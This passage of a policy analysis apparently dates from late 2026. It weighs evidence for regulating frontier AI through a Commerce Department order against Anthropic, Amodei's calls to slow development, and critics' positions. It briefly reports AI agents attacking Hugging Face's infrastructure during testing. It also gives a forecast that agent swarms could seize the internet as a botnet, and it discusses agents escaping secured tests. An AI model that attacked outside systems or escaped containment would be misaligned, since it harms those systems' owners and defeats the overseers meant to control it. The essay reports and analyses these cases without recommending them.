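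The regulation that Lutnick cited allows the department to require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. In June an official decided both what the danger was and whether it was acceptable. Amodei's proposal for binding rules uses an equally vague term, "unacceptable risks", but he wanted outside evaluators to test a model before anyone blocked it.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model and that the export bureau act only on a written finding from CAISI. For an emergency order, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm" and show its evidence to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

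The duty to inform Congress is the most useful of these ideas, because it would have exposed a weak case by 14 June without revealing anything to attackers. The 30-day limit would have made no difference to an order that lasted 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm is too strict, because the government could never act in time to prevent a first disaster.

### Requests backed by export controls

Semafor reports that on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown, apparently describing the same launch without naming the developer, writes that the company showed the government what its models could do and then limited the release at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step" towards broader availability in the coming weeks.

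No order compelled OpenAI to do this. But the department had just forced a competitor's best models offline, and Kessler later said companies knew that it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The request was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because it delayed a launch and took nothing away from existing users. It was also harder to check than a formal order, which a company can challenge in court, because nobody can easily challenge a request that the company has accepted.

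The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic shows why outside review matters. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the Atlantic Council says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. In August a court ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat.

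That ruling shows that officials had made a national security claim against the same company, and that the claim failed when a judge examined it. It doesn't show that the June order was a pretext, since the models' hacking abilities were real and a different department issued the order for different reasons. The ruling also came months after the designation, so ordinary litigation would be too slow to correct an order like the one in June.

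On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. As reported, it does not specify what the companies' outside auditors would have to find before a company must hold back a model, or whether the auditors would have to tell the government. It also sets no standard of evidence for the government's own decisions, so the Commerce Department could send another developer the same kind of letter.

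## Whether the threshold has been met

Amodei's view of what the evidence justified changed considerably in 2026. In January he thought it justified only disclosure rules. By June he wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In September he called on the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he outlined a law to slow it down. Some of his critics think the evidence justified strong rules much earlier, while others, including President Trump, think it still doesn't.

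### What changed between January and June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding rules. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if made badly. As with new aircraft, he wanted qualified outsiders to test each model and the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

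Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability he thought could disrupt finance, infrastructure and national security. Hacking was a surprising reason for him to change his mind. In January he had mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, because he thought they were much less likely than biological attacks to kill people and saw some hope that defenders could keep up.

Cyberattacks meet his January conditions, though more clearly now than in June. By June, criminals and state hackers were already using AI, so the danger was concrete, and testers could measure it. But the best public tests had used simulated networks that nobody was defending. AISI didn't publish its results on a hardened network until December, so he was a little early in calling the evidence "undeniable".

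On biological weapons he wrote only that the risks "may soon follow", which is close to what he had said in January. The main public trial had not settled whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. He added in a footnote that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and that a catastrophe could be much worse. These points justify a rule at a lower probability of catastrophe, but they aren't evidence that the danger is close.

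He placed loss of control even further from the threshold. In June, the public evidence for it came mostly from laboratory experiments, since OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until July. For automated research, he could cite only some early internal data from Anthropic.

The evidence met his own January standard for binding rules on only one of the four dangers, but he asked for them on all four. He has a good defence, which is that tests are far less burdensome than a halt and would supply the missing evidence on the other three. But this is an argument about the harm of waiting, whereas in January he wanted the evidence first, and he did not acknowledge lowering his standard.

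Amodei also wrote that a public backlash against unregulated AI had made policymakers unusually open to action. That was a sensible reason to propose a law when he did, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the models were.

He also left the burden of proof unclear. In one sentence he proposes blocking any model that does not meet high safety standards, so the developer would have to prove that it does. In his list of proposals, the government could block a model only after finding that it presents unacceptable risks. An inconclusive test would therefore block a model under the first rule but not under the second.

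Amodei reserved harsher measures for systems that resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and threaten humanity as a whole. He thought such systems might come relatively soon, but he gave no test for recognising them.

### The case for slowing down

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. Developers would take the time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable.

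The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic's measurements from the same month show no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That doesn't contradict his claim, since progress could still have sped up by half, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, although the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving no better, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions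 of dollars.

That is Amodei's most concrete warning of the year, because it specifies a mechanism, a date and a sum. The evidence for it is much less concrete. If capability doubles every four months, it will grow between 2.8-fold and 8-fold in the period he gave, and nobody knows whether that is enough to get from one company's servers to the whole internet. Even $200 billion would be about 20 times the estimated damage from NotPetya. The incident proves that agents can behave in this way, but Amodei extrapolated the scale, the date and the damage.

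A slowdown is also pointless unless someone uses the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about research, but legislatures and inspectors could have used those years to prepare regardless of what the models could do.

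Anthropic committed only to the first step of his plan, which lets evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access like an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this allows others to watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. Limits on pace would come from an agreement among companies in democratic countries, which would require an exemption from American competition law, and later from agreements with authoritarian governments.

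The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that anyone could verify an international limit. Amodei offers the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles as a model, but satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem domestically, but an international limit would require China to admit them too.

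*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. These include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The difference fits Amodei's argument that one company can't slow down much alone, and it means most of the slowdown depends on a law that Congress has not written.

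The November essay is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's draft bill. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should be "primarily a floor" and leave states free to go further in most areas. The draft reported in October would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic may have changed its position, or its chief executive and its lobbyists may want different laws.

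### Those who would have acted sooner

Mowshowitz objected to the threshold as soon as Amodei published it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that very burdensome measures need better evidence and wider agreement, but he objects that Anthropic had used the same reasoning against light, well-targeted measures, including, in his view, SB 1047. That is partly fair, although Anthropic came round to the bill after legislators amended it.

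He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that signs of serious danger might be sudden and hard to spot, so people should assume they might be in a dangerous situation "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". By January 2026 Amodei wanted strong evidence of danger before the government did much more.

Amodei could answer with his reasonable distinction between Anthropic's own conduct and laws that bind everyone. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause a month after the January essay, which makes it harder to argue that the company still holds itself to the stricter rule.

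This dispute is much more about the burden of proof and the risks of waiting than about facts. Mowshowitz gave less than a 10% chance that "powerful AI", Amodei's term for AI that would outperform Nobel laureates in most fields, would arrive by the end of 2027. He is less alarmed than Amodei about timing but wants to act earlier. One of his reasons is that the damage from biological attacks varies enormously, so the first competent attack could be catastrophic, yet each year without such an attack makes people more relaxed.

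In December he complained that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that AI can be built safely. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. If Amodei would not, then China isn't the decisive reason for opposing a pause, and the argument should move to the benefits of AI and the evidence that developers can control it.

Other critics want development to stop. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier development, using the 1980s nuclear freeze movement as its model. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Sanders calls it insane to keep expanding a technology that many experts say we can't control.

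Their best argument uses the developers' own words. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' project to Russian roulette. A company that believes the risk is this high can hardly demand more proof from its critics. Still, such estimates will not persuade people who think the companies are guessing, and those people would also be bound by a halt.

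The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Nobody has built such a system, and nobody can measure in advance whether an AI would be "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar describes the target. A ban would therefore need an earlier limit that inspectors could check, such as a cap on training computation, and the harm from the ban would depend on where Congress set that limit. Supporters and opponents disagree mainly about how bad a mistake would be, because supporters think a single failure would be irreversible.

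### Those who would still wait

Within days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. He also said that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, nothing else would matter. If they are right, slowing down could be the worst mistake even if the danger from AI is real. Much of this dispute is therefore about how much harm a wrong decision would do, and not only about whether the danger is real.

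The same article describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two countries. In the model, a larger advantage for the winner reduces the conditions under which any agreement to slow down is rational. An administration that believes the winner takes everything has therefore almost ruled out a deal before considering the evidence on safety.

The administration weakened its own case by forcing Anthropic's best models offline in June, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is imaginary. Slowing down is also less risky if the United States is far ahead, and Mowshowitz thinks its lead is larger than Amodei does. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China has so far agreed to a hotline for AI incidents, which falls far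 short of a limit on the pace of AI development.

Sceptics can also point out that no publicly known AI incident has come close to the harm named in California's law. This counts against anyone who predicted a catastrophe by now, but it is weak evidence about the next few years. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 20% a year, three years would still pass without one about half the time (0.8³, or 51%). If the chance were 1% a year, three years would pass without one 97% of the time. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. For most of those years, models were also too weak to attack anyone on their own.

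In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case for waiting. They argue that a model's abilities matter less than how people use it, and that organisations adopt new technology slowly, over decades in the most important cases, which gives society time to adapt. They expect familiar methods, such as limiting what a system can access and auditing what it does, to keep AI under control. They would put many defences against misuse outside the model, because the information available to it often doesn't show whether the person asking for help is honest.

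The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for part of this theory because it happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption therefore offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had failed to isolate its agents properly and that ordinary security would have prevented the attack. AISI's return to testing under tighter controls gives this reply some support. The disagreement is mostly factual, so better evidence could narrow it.

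In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave another reason to doubt that restrictions are needed. He argued that if everyone has access to similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. He also wanted people to measure a model's harm against what a search engine already provides. The first argument is fairly good for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, but much weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

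### Whether companies are shaping the test

When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* correctly predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using fear as marketing. In September David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

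The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps out competitors. Anthropic also has an unusual amount at stake, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between calling for restraint and asking investors to pay for growth.

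Stewart suspects the reverse, that the industry defines evidence so narrowly that the only choice left is to carry on. Both suspicions have some basis, because compliance costs favour large developers and a demand for proof of imminent danger protects them from restrictions. Neither suspicion helps a legislature determine whether the models are dangerous. The dispute is about trust, and the practical remedy is for someone other than the developers to set the threshold and judge whether a model has crossed it.

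OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. On 13 September Altman wrote that the company would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that developers could begin without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules. The two leading American developers therefore no longer dispute that some binding rules are justified, though they can still disagree with legislators over how strict the rules should be. OpenAI's support is not independent proof of danger, because it too could gain from a single national standard.

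### What voters want

Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. An AP-NORC poll in September had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

Voters can't determine how dangerous a model is, but they are entitled to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of proof. The exit poll is a poor guide to their views on either, because it combined AI with data centres, which people also oppose for local reasons such as electricity prices. The September poll is more useful because it weakens the objection that a slower pace would impose a minority's fears on everyone else, though Congress can't use it to choose between audits and a halt.

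### What should change people's minds

Few people in this debate have said what evidence would change their minds. The table lists, for each side, a suggested observation that should shift its view.

| Position | Main dispute | Observation that should weaken it | Has its side named one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down but don't stop (Amodei) | Facts and cost of error | Towards stopping: agents keep escaping from well-secured tests. Towards less restraint: outsiders find that AI is not speeding up research | Partly. He would stop if he came to think AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what would convince him |
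| Act earlier (Mowshowitz) | Burden of proof | Outsiders try and fail to find a flaw in a safety case for a much stronger model | Partly. He wants a better safety case but doesn't specify its contents |
| Ban superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Cost of error | Researchers can reliably predict how a more capable model will behave before anyone trains it | None reported |
| Pause until Congress acts (Irreplaceable) | Cost of error | The same | No. The pause would end with a law, not a finding about danger |
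| Keep racing (Trump) | Cost of error | China accepts limits that inspectors can verify, or an AI developed in America badly damages American systems | None reported |
| Treat AI as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Facts | Agents repeatedly defeat ordinary security that developers have applied carefully | Implied by their prediction that familiar controls will work |
| Spread access widely (Zuckerberg) | Facts | Attackers gain more than defenders from the same models | Partly. He would compare a model with a search engine |
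| Distrust the companies | Trust | Anthropic supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals, and accepts an outsider's decision to delay a model | None reported |

Amodei's botnet forecast, for March to September 2027, has the nearest deadline. He predicted an ability rather than an attack, so a year without an attack would not refute him. AISI or another tester could give a swarm of the newest agents a large simulated network with human defenders and see whether the agents can take control of it and keep it. If the defenders still win easily in September 2027, he was wrong about the timing, and the case for a slowdown will be weaker. If the agents keep control for weeks, sceptics will no longer be able to rely on the small amount of damage so far as their argument.
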